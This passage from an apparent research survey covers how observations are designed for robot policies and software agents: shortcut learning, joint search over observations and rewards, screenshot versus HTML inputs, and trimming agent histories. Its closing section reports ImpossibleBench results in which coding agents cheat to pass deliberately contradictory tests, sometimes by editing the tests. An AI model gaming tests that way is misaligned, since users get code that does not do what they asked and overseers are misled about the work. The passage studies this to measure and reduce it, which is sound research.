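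The other condition is a full view of the task. With only an overhead camera, the policy without readings succeeded in 22% of trials at new table heights. In the same tests, one normal wrist camera raised this to 87%, and two wide-angle wrist cameras raised it to 98%.

The overhead camera then caused failures of its own. Raising the table changes the overhead view, but a wrist camera rises with the gripper, so its view stays much the same. With the table at 100 cm, the policy failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. When the pen holder was 20 cm from its usual place, removing the overhead view raised the success rate from 0% to 80%.

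### Choosing cameras

Hsu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They found that a camera on the robot's hand led to faster learning and better performance in new conditions than a fixed camera, as long as the hand camera showed enough of the task. When it didn't, the policy also needed the fixed camera, although adding it made the policy less reliable in new conditions.

In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested different sets of cameras on tasks where a robot has to move around a room. The robot, also called Pixel, is a wheeled humanoid with one camera on its head and one on each wrist. They trained a separate policy for each task and set of cameras, and ran each policy 20 times. The scores are the average percentage of each task the robot completed. The first three tasks used demonstrations by people wearing sensors, and the last three used demonstrations by people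 controlling the robot remotely.

| Task | All cameras | Head only | Wrists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away a toy | 75.0 | 5.0 | 82.5 |
| Tidying pillows | 95.0 | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| Throwing away a cup | 76.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| Vacuuming a table | 65.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Fetching a snack | 88.3 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Hanging up a jacket | 82.9 | 78.6 | 58.6 |

The full set had the best average for both kinds of demonstration. Without wrist cameras, the robot couldn't line up its grasp on a toy or find the vacuum cleaner's power button. Without the head camera, it had trouble searching the room for the bin, and the jacket could cover both wrist cameras at once.

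On three tasks, a smaller set of cameras scored higher than the full set, but the differences are small compared with the variation between trials, so they are weak evidence that an extra camera did harm. The contrast with the pen task makes sense, because the wrist cameras in that task already showed everything the robot needed, while Pixel often had to look for things.

Tao and colleagues left body readings out of all their policies because the human demonstrations had no equivalent, so their results don't show whether the readings would have helped. On their three remote-controlled tasks, absolute joint targets scored 86.3%, against 78.7% for relative movements. Relative movements are therefore not always better, though they may be essential when objects end up outside the range of the demonstrations.

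### Shortcuts in large robot policies

π₀ is a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy built on a model that has already learned from large numbers of images and texts. Such a policy might seem less likely to fall for a crude shortcut, but its robot training can still reward one.

*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Let v be the camera images, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Suppose the images nearly determine the instruction in the training data, so that the remaining uncertainty H(ℓ | v) is at most ε. Then the lowest possible training losses satisfy

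L(images and instruction) ≤ L(images only) ≤ L(images and instruction) + ε.

If one scene in a hundred came with two equally likely instructions and every other scene with one, ε would be 0.01 bits. A policy that ignored the instruction would have almost the same training loss as one that followed it, and *APT* argues that training favours the policy that ignores it because that policy is simpler. The outcome can't depend on the data alone, though, because *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that pretrained models varied substantially in how much they relied on visual shortcuts after training on the same dataset.

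*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in a policy based on π₀.₅, the successor to π₀. The robot had to put a named object into a named container in 50 arrangements not seen in training. Two further tests of 50 trials each checked whether the robot would reach for the wrong object if that object was near its wrist camera, and whether it would lift its gripper after closing it on nothing.

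| Training | Task success | Reached for wrong object | Lifted empty gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Noise and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Targeted changes to the data | 84% | 20% | 24% |

More demonstrations of the same kind barely affected the shortcuts because they repeated two patterns. In successful demonstrations, the object filling the wrist camera's view is nearly always the right one, since the person is reaching for it, and a lift always follows a closed gripper.

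Removing the wrist camera made the robot much less likely to reach for the wrong object, but in a separate test it chose the right object only 48% of the time, compared with 88% for the standard policy. The change would have looked like an improvement in a test that measured only resistance to distraction.

To catch such cases, Liu and colleagues make two kinds of edit to a policy's inputs. One kind, such as adding an irrelevant object, should leave the action unchanged, and R measures how much the action changes anyway. The other kind, such as naming a different object, should change the action, and S measures how much of the required change the policy makes. Their score is

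2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores an input entirely has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, this score correlated at 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

### When body readings help

*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the empty-gripper problem by making a robot close its gripper too early while picking up a cup. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on towards the box without the cup. With its body readings set to zero, it did so in only 17 trials and otherwise went back for the cup. But zeroing the readings also cut its success rate in normal use from 70% to 40%. If the policy was trained with real readings, zeros were outside its training data, so the drop may be larger than it would be for a policy trained without readings.

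*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained with and without proprioceptive readings, using 45 simulated kitchen tasks. The average success rate was 54.6% without the readings and between 55.7% and 57.7% with them, depending on how they entered the network. Only the largest gain was statistically clear.

History can be useful memory as well as a source of copying. A short history of readings helped more on tasks with several stages. When the last eight readings went directly into the part of the network that generates actions, the policy succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% when it received the current reading repeated eight times. Much longer histories hurt performance, especially on knobs and switches that need precise movements.

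These gains are consistent with the pen experiment. The kitchen demonstrations covered many scenes and starting positions, so the gripper's position alone would seldom have predicted the right action. The multi-stage tests also used the same types of task as the training, whereas Zhao and colleagues moved the table outside the range of their demonstrations.

Lu and colleagues show that the harm can come from how a policy learns to use body readings. On eight simulated tasks, policies that received only images succeeded 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for policies that also received body readings. To find out when the readings hurt performance, the researchers let an images-only policy assemble an object and handed control to the other policy for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference while the arm continued a movement, but caused failures when the arm had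 to find its next target.

They argue that body readings reduce the training error quickly, so the network learns less from small changes in the images. They therefore slowed learning from body readings around changes of movement, which raised the average to 80.7%, well above the policy without readings. On a threading task, which demands precision, success was 33.2% with ordinary training, 43.6% without readings and 53.0% with the adjusted training.

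### Choosing a remedy

More varied data is the most direct remedy when the designer knows what will change and can record enough examples. The variation has to break the link between the shortcut and the right action. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with body readings on 300 demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm, but it still succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights were outside the training range, so a policy trained on demonstrations from 70 to 95 cm might have done much better.

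The data changes that worked in *PerturBot* were more specific. Liu and colleagues inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, but only away from the gripper's path, so the recorded movement remained correct. When they placed the objects anywhere, including in the gripper's path, task success was 40%, slightly below the standard policy's. They also wrote more detailed instructions and added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot had actually done. Changing the policy's inputs could not fully replace these recordings, because a policy can't learn what follows an empty grasp from demonstrations in which every grasp succeeds.

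Adding noise takes less work because it needs no new recordings. In the pen task, random errors of up to 5 cm in the height reading didn't reduce success at the training height, and they helped more at 72 cm than at 90 cm. But noise works by making a reading less reliable, so it is a poor choice if the task needs that reading to be precise. It also has to affect the right input, and the general noise and dropout in *PerturBot* helped very little.

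Dropout, which randomly blanks inputs during training, lets a policy keep a useful reading. It raised the average across Lu and colleagues' eight tasks from 62.8% to 73.3%, about the same as removing the readings. It did better than removal on threading and worse on picking up and placing an object. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped with the car and the hopper, but with only one of the three Atari games. Dropout makes most sense when the sensor may also fail in use, because the policy has already trained without it.

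Corrections from an expert address the problem more generally. In DAgger, the standard method, the policy acts, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and the policy trains again on those labels. A car that wrongly stays stopped produces examples in which the last action was "wait" and the right one is "go", so repeating the last action no longer fits the data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls this method general but expensive, and says nobody has shown that the more specialised fixes transfer from one kind of shortcut to another. The method can also be dangerous, because it lets a half-trained car get into the situations that the expert needs to label.

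de Haan and colleagues reduced the number of corrections by training one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off. They then tried out different subsets and kept the best, judging them by the expert's answers or by the reward they earned. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to match this method on the car task and tens of thousands on the hopper. The search works best if each input represents a separate fact, and asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games, where only the reward identified good subsets.

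Removing an input is the best choice when the remaining inputs cover the whole task and the removed one is likely to take values in use that were not in the training data. The pen task met both conditions once the robot had wide-angle cameras. Removing the input also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for learning and the retraining needed to move a shirt-folding policy to a different robot.

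Removing an input can make a policy less safe as well as less precise. Zhao and colleagues report that their policies without body readings may need retraining when the background changes, and that an idle second arm occasionally moved unexpectedly. Removing the speed reading from a driving policy stops it from using speed as a cue to repeat its last action, but the policy then can't tell from a single image how fast it is going. Pixel avoids part of this problem by giving joint readings to a separate controller instead of the learned policy. The controller uses them to keep the joints within their limits and stop the robot's arms from hitting its body.

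## Designing observations and rewards together

Most of the experiments so far varied what an agent observes and kept the reward or the demonstrations the same. They show that observations matter, but not whether they matter as much as rewards. Comparing the two requires experiments that vary both on the same task.

### When the full state is a bad observation

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Position*. They took three simulated robots that learn well because engineers had carefully designed the training: a humanoid, a robot hand that manipulates an object, and a four-legged robot. Then they replaced one engineered part of the training setup at a time with a plain version and retrained. The plain reward scores only the final objective, so it is usually sparse, and the plain observation is the entire simulator state. They scored every policy in an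 environment where all the parts were plain.

| Part replaced | Humanoid | Robot hand | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Reward (now sparse) | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Observations (now the raw state) | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| Actions (now motor torques) | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Early end to failed episodes (now a time limit) | 705 | 0 | −43 |

The humanoid lost its whole score with raw observations but only about 30% with a sparse reward. The hand did badly with either change, and slightly worse with the sparse reward. The two changes hurt the four-legged robot's performance about equally. So observations can matter as much as rewards. These results don't support a general ranking, partly because there is no clear way to compare the size of removing a designed reward with that of removing a designed observation. The choice of actions and the rule for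 ending episodes sometimes mattered just as much.

The raw state contained more information than the hand-designed observations, so the robots didn't fail for lack of information. In principle, a policy that received the raw state could have done everything the original policy did. The main change was in the form of the information. For the four-legged robot, engineers had converted velocities to the robot's own frame of reference, replaced its orientation with the direction of gravity, scaled the numbers and dropped variables it didn't need. Park and colleagues didn't test these steps separately, so the damage may have come from awkward coordinates, badly scaled numbers or unneeded variables. Awkward coordinates alone seem an unlikely cause, since Kim and Ha's simulated robots learned about equally well from joint angles and from positions in space.

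Park and colleagues didn't show that every learning algorithm would fail to learn the humanoid's task from the raw state, so their description of it as "completely unlearnable" is too strong.

They also argued that attempts to automate this preparation had focused too narrowly on rewards. They used Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes reward programs, trains agents on them and revises the most successful ones, but had it design the four-legged robot's observations instead. With GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates, the resulting robot scored 0.967, compared with 0.973 for the human design. When Eureka designed both the observations and the reward, the score fell to 0.196.

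Designing one part at a time doesn't avoid this problem. Park and colleagues tried improving each part in turn, choosing between the plain version and the human one. In all three environments, this method could stop at a design that no single change would improve, even though changing two or more parts together would.

### How a joint search works

Two years later, Jaswal and colleagues got a joint search to work with a system called LIMEN. It runs as follows:

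1. A language model receives a description of the task and of the simulator's variables. It writes two short programs, one that turns the state into an observation and one that calculates the reward.
2. LIMEN checks that the programs run. On gridworld tasks, it also does a short training run and drops any design that almost never succeeds.
3. It trains three agents from scratch on the surviving design and averages their success rates.
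4. It stores the design in an archive sorted by the number of inputs and the complexity of the reward program. This keeps different kinds of design available, so the search doesn't settle on one too early.
5. It picks a stored design, usually favouring high scorers, and shows the language model its code along with the best designs and recent failures. The model writes a new version, and the cycle repeats until it has tried 30.

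The feedback makes a large difference. Without it, 30 designs written by the same language model averaged 2.1% success on a medium-difficulty grid task and 0.8% on a hard one. The best designs from the full search reached 97% and 76%.

Jaswal and colleagues chose each winner from 30 candidates using three agents per candidate. Part of a winner's score may have been luck, so they retrained the winners with ten new random seeds. The success rate fell from 67% to 45% on one robot task and rose from 76% to 85% on the hard grid task, where training was somewhat longer.

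### Some tasks need better observations, others a better reward

With ten seeds, joint search reached 99% on the easy grid task (picking up an object), 99% on the medium one (putting one object next to another) and 85% on the hard one (a longer version across four rooms). It reached 45% on making a robot arm follow a moving target and 48% on keeping a four-legged robot in place while something pushes it.

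Searching for a reward alone, with the default observations, reached 19% on the medium task and 1% on the hard one. Searching for observations alone, with a reward given only for success, reached 99% on the medium task during the search, so designing a reward added almost nothing there. On the arm, by contrast, observation-only search got 0%, while reward-only search got 70% and beat joint search by a wide margin.

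Jaswal and colleagues conclude that observations limit the grid tasks, while rewards often limit the robot tasks. The arm is good evidence for the claim about rewards, because the raw state already contained what the policy needed. The grid results are harder to interpret because the default observation covers only a 7 × 7 patch around the agent, while the programs that LIMEN writes can scan the whole grid. These programs therefore change the content of the observation as well as its form, unlike the change in Park and colleagues' experiment.

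These programs can also compute things the policy would otherwise have to work out. On the medium task, the winning program outputs the positions of both objects, the agent's stage in the task, and the best free cell for putting the object down, so the agent doesn't have to learn how to choose that cell. Part of the gain from "better observations" therefore comes from having a language model program part of the solution.

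Joint search did worse on the arm than reward-only search, even though it was free to keep the raw state. A perfect search would never do worse for having more options, but one that tries only 30 designs easily can. The winning design had 94 inputs, including predictions of where the target would go next. Jaswal and colleagues blame this complexity and suggest penalising designs with many inputs.

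The results also vary between searches, and the main figures come from only one search per task. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the grid searches five times, every search reached at least 87% on the medium task. On the hard task, two searches reached 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. The 85% result comes from one of the two successful searches.

LIMEN also depends on a success measure F that people can trust. This is easy to provide when success means keeping the arm within 2 centimetres of its target on average. If F were wrong in some cases, the search would favour observations and rewards that led agents to exploit those errors. Even with an automatic search, people therefore still have to define success, and F needs access to enough of the state to measure it.

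The designs may not transfer to real robots. The programs read the simulator's state directly. For example, the winning design for the four-legged robot includes the force currently pushing on the robot, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### When the training method is the limit

LIMEN changes observations and rewards but always trains agents the same way. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also lets a language model choose the learning algorithm and its settings. Its results suggest that some apparent problems with observations are really problems with training.

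In one task, an agent in a small grid must fetch a key, open a door and leave. Without access to expert-designed rewards or extra inputs, LIMEN's agents never succeeded, while FARL's always did. FARL's winning design used the raw input unchanged. In a separate test on this task, changing only the learning algorithm and its settings raised success from 20% to 100%.

Jin and colleagues tested the form of observations more cleanly, using a simulated hand that has to carry an object to a target. They compared two sets of inputs calculated from the same 84 numbers. One had 111 features. The other left out seven features describing relative positions, leaving 104 but no less information. With the same reward and training, the hand brought the object close to the target in 60% of episodes with the larger set and 38% with the smaller one. After a change in the training settings, it completed the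 whole task in 97% and 91% of episodes, respectively. The two pairs of figures measure different stages of the task, but they suggest that better training made up for much of the smaller set's disadvantage.

The comparison with LIMEN is less informative because, on the hand task, where LIMEN also scored 0%, FARL used about 408 million training steps in its search and LIMEN used 55 million. A third task, opening a door with a robot arm, shows that a failed search proves little. LIMEN solved it every time, but FARL never did when Jin and colleagues restricted it to searching over observations and rewards, as LIMEN does. Both systems were searching for the same kinds of program, so the difference must come from how they searched or trained.

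### Choosing inputs from a list

A search for useful observations doesn't need a language model if the designer can list the candidate inputs. Kim and Ha start with a robot's basic sensors and add one randomly chosen group of inputs at a time, such as the body's velocity or its contacts with the ground. They briefly train a policy on the expanded set and keep the new group only if the score improves. They then use the scrambling test described earlier to remove inputs that aren't helping.

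That test can give the wrong answer if the policy relies too heavily on a harmful input. Kim and Ha tried it on a one-legged hopper that received its horizontal position, an input that slows learning. When they blanked out 10% of inputs at random during training, the policy scored 1,051, and scrambling the position raised the score to 1,451, so the test correctly marked the position as harmful. When they blanked out only 1%, the policy scored 2,685, and scrambling the position cut the score to 983, so the same input looked essential.

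The search chose the body's velocity in 26 of 30 runs on the three tasks that involve moving forward, but chose contact sensors in only five. Agents using the inputs it chose learned at least as fast as agents using the standard inputs on three of the four tasks. It failed on the half-cheetah, which learns well from few inputs, because the search tends to add more inputs than it removes.

*A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2025) extended this kind of search to observations and rewards together for agents that control power grids. Of its 15 design choices, five concern the reward and five concern whether to add groups of measurements, such as the load on each line. These measurements are redundant, because the agent could calculate them from the power flowing in and out at each point. An optimiser tried 100 combinations, and its best designs matched or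 beat a carefully made human design on all five problems tested.

None of these searches can find a fact that is missing from the list or the simulator. In *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Keramati and Brunskill present an algorithm that shows a person where information seems to be missing. Suppose a tutoring program records only whether a student solved a problem. The algorithm treats each observation as if it covered two different situations and uses past data to estimate which one applied each time. It then estimates how much better the program could do if it could tell them apart. If the gain is large enough and the best policy would change, it prompts the designer for a feature that separates them. The designer might realise that some students solve the problem but are frustrated, and add a webcam to detect this.

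The algorithm searches directly for aliasing. In a small maze, it found two places that looked identical but required different moves, and the agent then learned the best route. But in these tests, a program played the role of designer, accepting each proposal and supplying the requested distinction. A real designer may not know what the hidden difference is, or may have no sensor that detects it.

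### Have researchers neglected observations?

The literature on automating reward design is larger than the one on automating observation design. Sowerby (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, calls the reward function "arguably the most important knob designers have". The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) describes how large models help reinforcement learning by improving reward functions and policy networks, and does not include observations. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) traces a series of systems that followed Eureka, each with a new way of searching for rewards. *ROOT* (2026), another paper about discovering rewards, cites at least eight more papers on getting rewards from language or vision models.

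It is easier to overlook work on observations than to show that none exists. Wolgast and Nieße name Kim and Ha's algorithm as the only automated search for observation spaces. In the same year, Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025) listed four systems in *Agent²* in which a language model rewrites an agent's inputs or adds to them. Jaswal and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had searched for observation and reward programs together before, although Park and colleagues had tried it unsuccessfully with Eureka.

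*Agent²* has a language model redesign observations, actions and rewards. This improved results in 83% of the cases tested, but Wei and colleagues changed all three together, so nobody can tell how much the observations contributed.

People who build software agents seem to pay more attention to observations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the observation space first among the things to design, ahead of actions, rewards and the structure of episodes. Elsewhere, trial and error is still common. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) trains an agent to choose informative test signals for a physical system. There was no standard set of observations for this task, so the researchers tried several and kept the one that earned the most reward in training, a method that can't detect whether the agent earned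 that reward through a shortcut.

Researchers have automated reward design more than observation design, as Park and colleagues noted in 2024, but the gap has narrowed since then.

### One policy for many camera layouts

An observation function can also make a policy less dependent on particular hardware. A drone policy trained with one set of cameras usually fails if someone moves a camera or adds another, because the same image position now corresponds to a different direction.

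In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) solve this before the data reach the policy. Their software uses each depth camera's known position and lens to work out where every measured point lies relative to the drone. It combines the points into a single map of distances in all directions, keeping the nearest point where cameras overlap. A second map, the mask, marks which directions the cameras cover, because the policy could otherwise mistake a blind spot for open space.

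A single policy trained in simulation with one to four cameras in random positions reached its goal in 78% of flights with one camera and 94% with four. With five to seven cameras, more than it had in training, it succeeded in 94–95% of flights. On eight fixed layouts, it succeeded in 93% of flights on average, compared with 95% for policies trained separately for each layout. On a real drone whose only working camera pointed away from the goal, the policy turned the drone around before flying forward.

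The mask raised the success rate only when the network was also trained to reconstruct both maps from its internal summary, which encourages it to retain their contents. With both the mask and this extra training, the policy succeeded in 88% of flights on average, compared with 76% with neither. With the mask alone, the network hadn't learned to use the information about its blind spots well. It crashed slightly less often than with neither but succeeded in only 66% of flights, because twice as many ran out of time.

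### Do large networks make this unnecessary?

One objection is that only small networks need this careful design. A large enough network, trained on enough raw sensor data, should learn for itself which inputs matter and how to combine them. On this view, the humanoid failed on the raw state only because its training was too weak.

Jin and colleagues' results give this view some support. Their agent solved the key-and-door task from its raw input once it had a suitable reward and learning algorithm, and better training narrowed the gap between the two sets of features for the hand. Large navigation models also handle several cameras without a hand-built map, and Rehberg and Alexis describe one that accepts up to eight.

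They object that such models are too slow to avoid nearby obstacles, and that the eight-camera model needs a graphics processor outside the robot. Their own policy runs on the drone's computer ten times a second. They add that the large model was trained on only six basic camera layouts, so it may not cope with arbitrary ones. But they didn't test the large model against their own policy, and faster hardware would weaken their objection about speed.

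The shortcuts in the previous section are a more serious problem for the objection, because policies built on π₀ and its successor learned them despite their size and pretraining. Scale helps a network convert its inputs into a useful form, but training still doesn't penalize the network for relying on an input that predicts the right action throughout the training data. More varied data can help, but usually only if someone already knows about the shortcut.

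Nor can a larger network recover a fact that no sensor recorded, as with the delivery cart that measures only distance.

The objection is therefore strongest for form. Language models may also take over much of the remaining work on form, as LIMEN and FARL have begun to do, but people still decide what information these systems can use. Before FARL began its search on the hand task, Jin and colleagues added 45 numbers to the standard 39 inputs, giving velocities and the positions of the palm, object and target. The standard design, which scored 1%, didn't receive these numbers, so some of FARL's advantage over it may come from information that people chose to add.

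## What software agents are shown

A robot's designers can choose only among the facts its sensors record, whereas for an agent built on a language model, nearly all the choices about what to show it are made in software. The agent observes text and images: its instructions, the user's request, the output of the tools it calls (including files and web pages they return), and whatever remains of its earlier steps. A program called the *harness* assembles this material, sends it to the model and carries out the model's actions.

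### One step of a coding agent

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write the history of a coding agent before step t as

τₜ₋₁ = (o_sys, o_user, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)).

The model's history begins with the developers' standing instructions, o_sys, and the user's task, o_user. Each later step adds the model's reasoning r, its action a and the resulting observation o. The model produces its next reasoning and action from this history.

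Suppose the agent is fixing a bug and wants to read the file that caused an error. People have made decisions at every point in the step:

1. The harness sends the history to the model. The developers wrote the standing instructions and the user described the bug, and either may have left out something important.
2. The model chooses a tool and asks it to open the file. Someone decided which tools to offer. Without a search tool, the agent may have to open one file after another.
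3. The tool looks for the file in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of a computer system. Someone decided whether the sandbox contains the tests, the project's past versions and a connection to the web.
4. The tool returns some text. Its author decided whether to return the whole file or only part of it, and how to word error messages.
5. The harness adds the text to the history. Its developers decided when to shorten or delete older steps.

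The sandbox and the tool together implement φ, which turns the state of the project into an observation. The harness controls the agent's memory.

SWE-agent, a 2024 system, was an early attempt to design an interface for a language model instead of a person. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, say its tools for editing files, moving around a project and running tests raised performance substantially. But these tools change what the agent can do as well as what it observes, so the gain doesn't measure the value of better observations alone.

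### Screens as text or pictures

A screenshot gives an agent that uses websites or desktop programs different information from HTML or an accessibility tree. HTML can include a link's destination, which a screenshot usually lacks, while a screenshot shows whether a pop-up is covering a button. Designers also mix formats. Hartmann and Koller describe systems that draw boxes around the clickable parts of a screenshot or add labels to its icons.

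The format also affects how the agent acts. An agent that receives a list of page elements can name the button to click, but one that receives only a screenshot has to give coordinates, so it clicks in the wrong place if it misjudges where the button is.

Models are still less reliable with images than with text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On the strictest score, a model passed a group only if it answered every variant correctly four times in a row. The top nine models passed 83–97% of the text-only groups and 64–89% of the groups with images.

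Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions included an image. The largest single cause, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path, the kind of mistake that leads to a misplaced click.

Extra reasoning helped far less with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation, but a model that has misread a picture presumably reasons from the misreading. At least three out of four people had correctly answered the original question in each group, so the pictures contained the necessary information and the problem was its form.

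Different kinds of questions were hard for people and for models. People were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%), while models scored 83% and 98% on those categories. People and models weren't given the same set of questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared. That order suggests that a designer who chooses screenshots because they look clear to a person may be choosing the agent's weaker format.

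None of this directly compares screenshots with HTML. The text and image questions were different, the researchers had selected questions that some model had already got wrong, and the models couldn't use tools, such as one to enlarge part of an image. A fair test would give one agent the same pages in both formats. The result would probably depend on the model, since adding images lowered the strict score by 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and by 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

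The five best models answered 96–98% of all the questions correctly on a single try, so they would probably read most screenshots correctly. But an agent may have to read dozens. If it misread one in a hundred, it would have only about a 61% chance of reading 50 without a mistake. The next screenshot might reveal a mistake, however.

### How much history to keep

Tool outputs made up about 84% of the text in an average SWE-agent step, according to Lindenbauer and colleagues. Long histories take a lot of compute because the model has to process them again at every step. Models are also worse at using a fact when it is buried in a long text.

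Harnesses therefore shorten the history. *CTXAgent*, a 2026 paper on agents that manage their own histories, describes the default settings of two coding products. Claude Code trims old tool results and, near the model's context limit, replaces the history with a structured summary. Codex summarises the history at a set limit and keeps the user's most recent messages.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared three ways of managing an agent's history on 500 bugs from real software projects. The first kept the full history. The second replaced tool outputs more than about ten steps old with a short placeholder, but kept all the agent's reasoning and actions. The third had a model summarise older steps and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed and the average cost per bug.

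| Model | Full history | Old outputs dropped | Older steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

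In four of the five rows, both ways of shortening the history cut costs by 40–60%. Most of the differences in bugs fixed are small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fixed significantly fewer bugs with either method. Summarising was no better overall than dropping old outputs, at least for these 2025 models.

Dropping old outputs may work well for coding because the agent can usually open a file again. *Slipstream* (2026) argues that this approach is brittle on long tasks, because a detail that seems incidental may become necessary later. Lindenbauer and colleagues found a similar problem in another harness, OpenHands, where performance fell drastically when they kept outputs from only ten steps and recovered when they kept 58. They suspect this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes them, so ten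 steps in OpenHands contain less useful information.

Summarizing old outputs instead of dropping them also affected when agents stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries and 44 without the old outputs. The researchers suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. But Qwen3-32B without reasoning took longer when they dropped its old outputs, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

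In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from summarising. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and replaced its whole history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent could then take only as many further actions as the original run had needed. With summaries written by 12 recent models, it completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best model's summaries.

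The results probably differ partly because Lindenbauer and colleagues always kept the last ten steps in full, while this test kept none. The limit on actions may also explain some of the failures, since a second attempt could need a few more steps than the first even with nothing missing.

How much the agent lost depended on where it had stored its progress. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged across the 12 models in the columns with summaries. In the last column, the researchers also undid the agent's changes to the project's files, but the agent still had only its remaining actions.

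| Progress when history was removed | Web search, summary | Coding, summary | Coding, no summary | Coding, no summary, files reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A coding agent stores much of its progress in the files it has edited, which it can reread at any time. Three quarters of the way through, it could finish 71.9% of tasks from the edited files alone. A search agent's findings exist mainly in its history, so it has to search again for any fact the summary omits. Each row covers a different set of only about 32 coding tasks, so the small differences mean little. The 56-point gap in the last row between keeping and resetting the files is too large to dismiss for that reason.

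Summaries can leave things out or mislead an agent. Chen and colleagues found that when information was missing, agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, agents tended to stop too early.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined a widely used method of summarising and found that 67.7% of the unfinished work recorded in the summaries had no source in the tools' outputs. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure traced back to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary. An entry without a source isn't necessarily wrong, because a plan is the agent's own idea, but once it is in the summary, the agent may treat its own guess as an established fact. Swamy and colleagues' students similarly mistook their own first guess for the teacher's choice.

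### Hidden tests

Withholding information can also be part of specifying a task. Coding agents can often see the automatic tests used to judge their work. Seeing the tests helps an agent find mistakes, but it also lets the agent write code that passes them without doing what the user asked.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, they changed tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while the test required 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, so any pass counted as cheating. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single expected value was wrong, and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other.

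Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks, whose tests had not been altered. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly in that way. However, an agent could still read the tests and write code that returned the expected answer for a particular case.

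Hiding tests changes φ, whereas making them read-only just removes an action. An agent that can't read a faulty test is unlikely to give the wrong answer the test requires, unless it gets lucky or writes code that accepts many possible answers. For the same reason, the delivery cart couldn't treat people and cartons differently, but here the limit prevents behaviour that the designer doesn't want. The near-zero rate doesn't mean that the agents had become more honest.

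Hiding tests hurts honest performance partly because tests can contain requirements that the instructions omit. OpenAI describes a benchmark task whose hidden test requires two spaces at the start of a line, although the example in the instructions has only one, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. The *ImpossibleBench* tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has stopped using, partly because some of its tests were flawed. Some of the measured drop in performance from hiding tests may therefore come from omitted requirements. Designers could reduce that drop by adding those requirements to the instructions.

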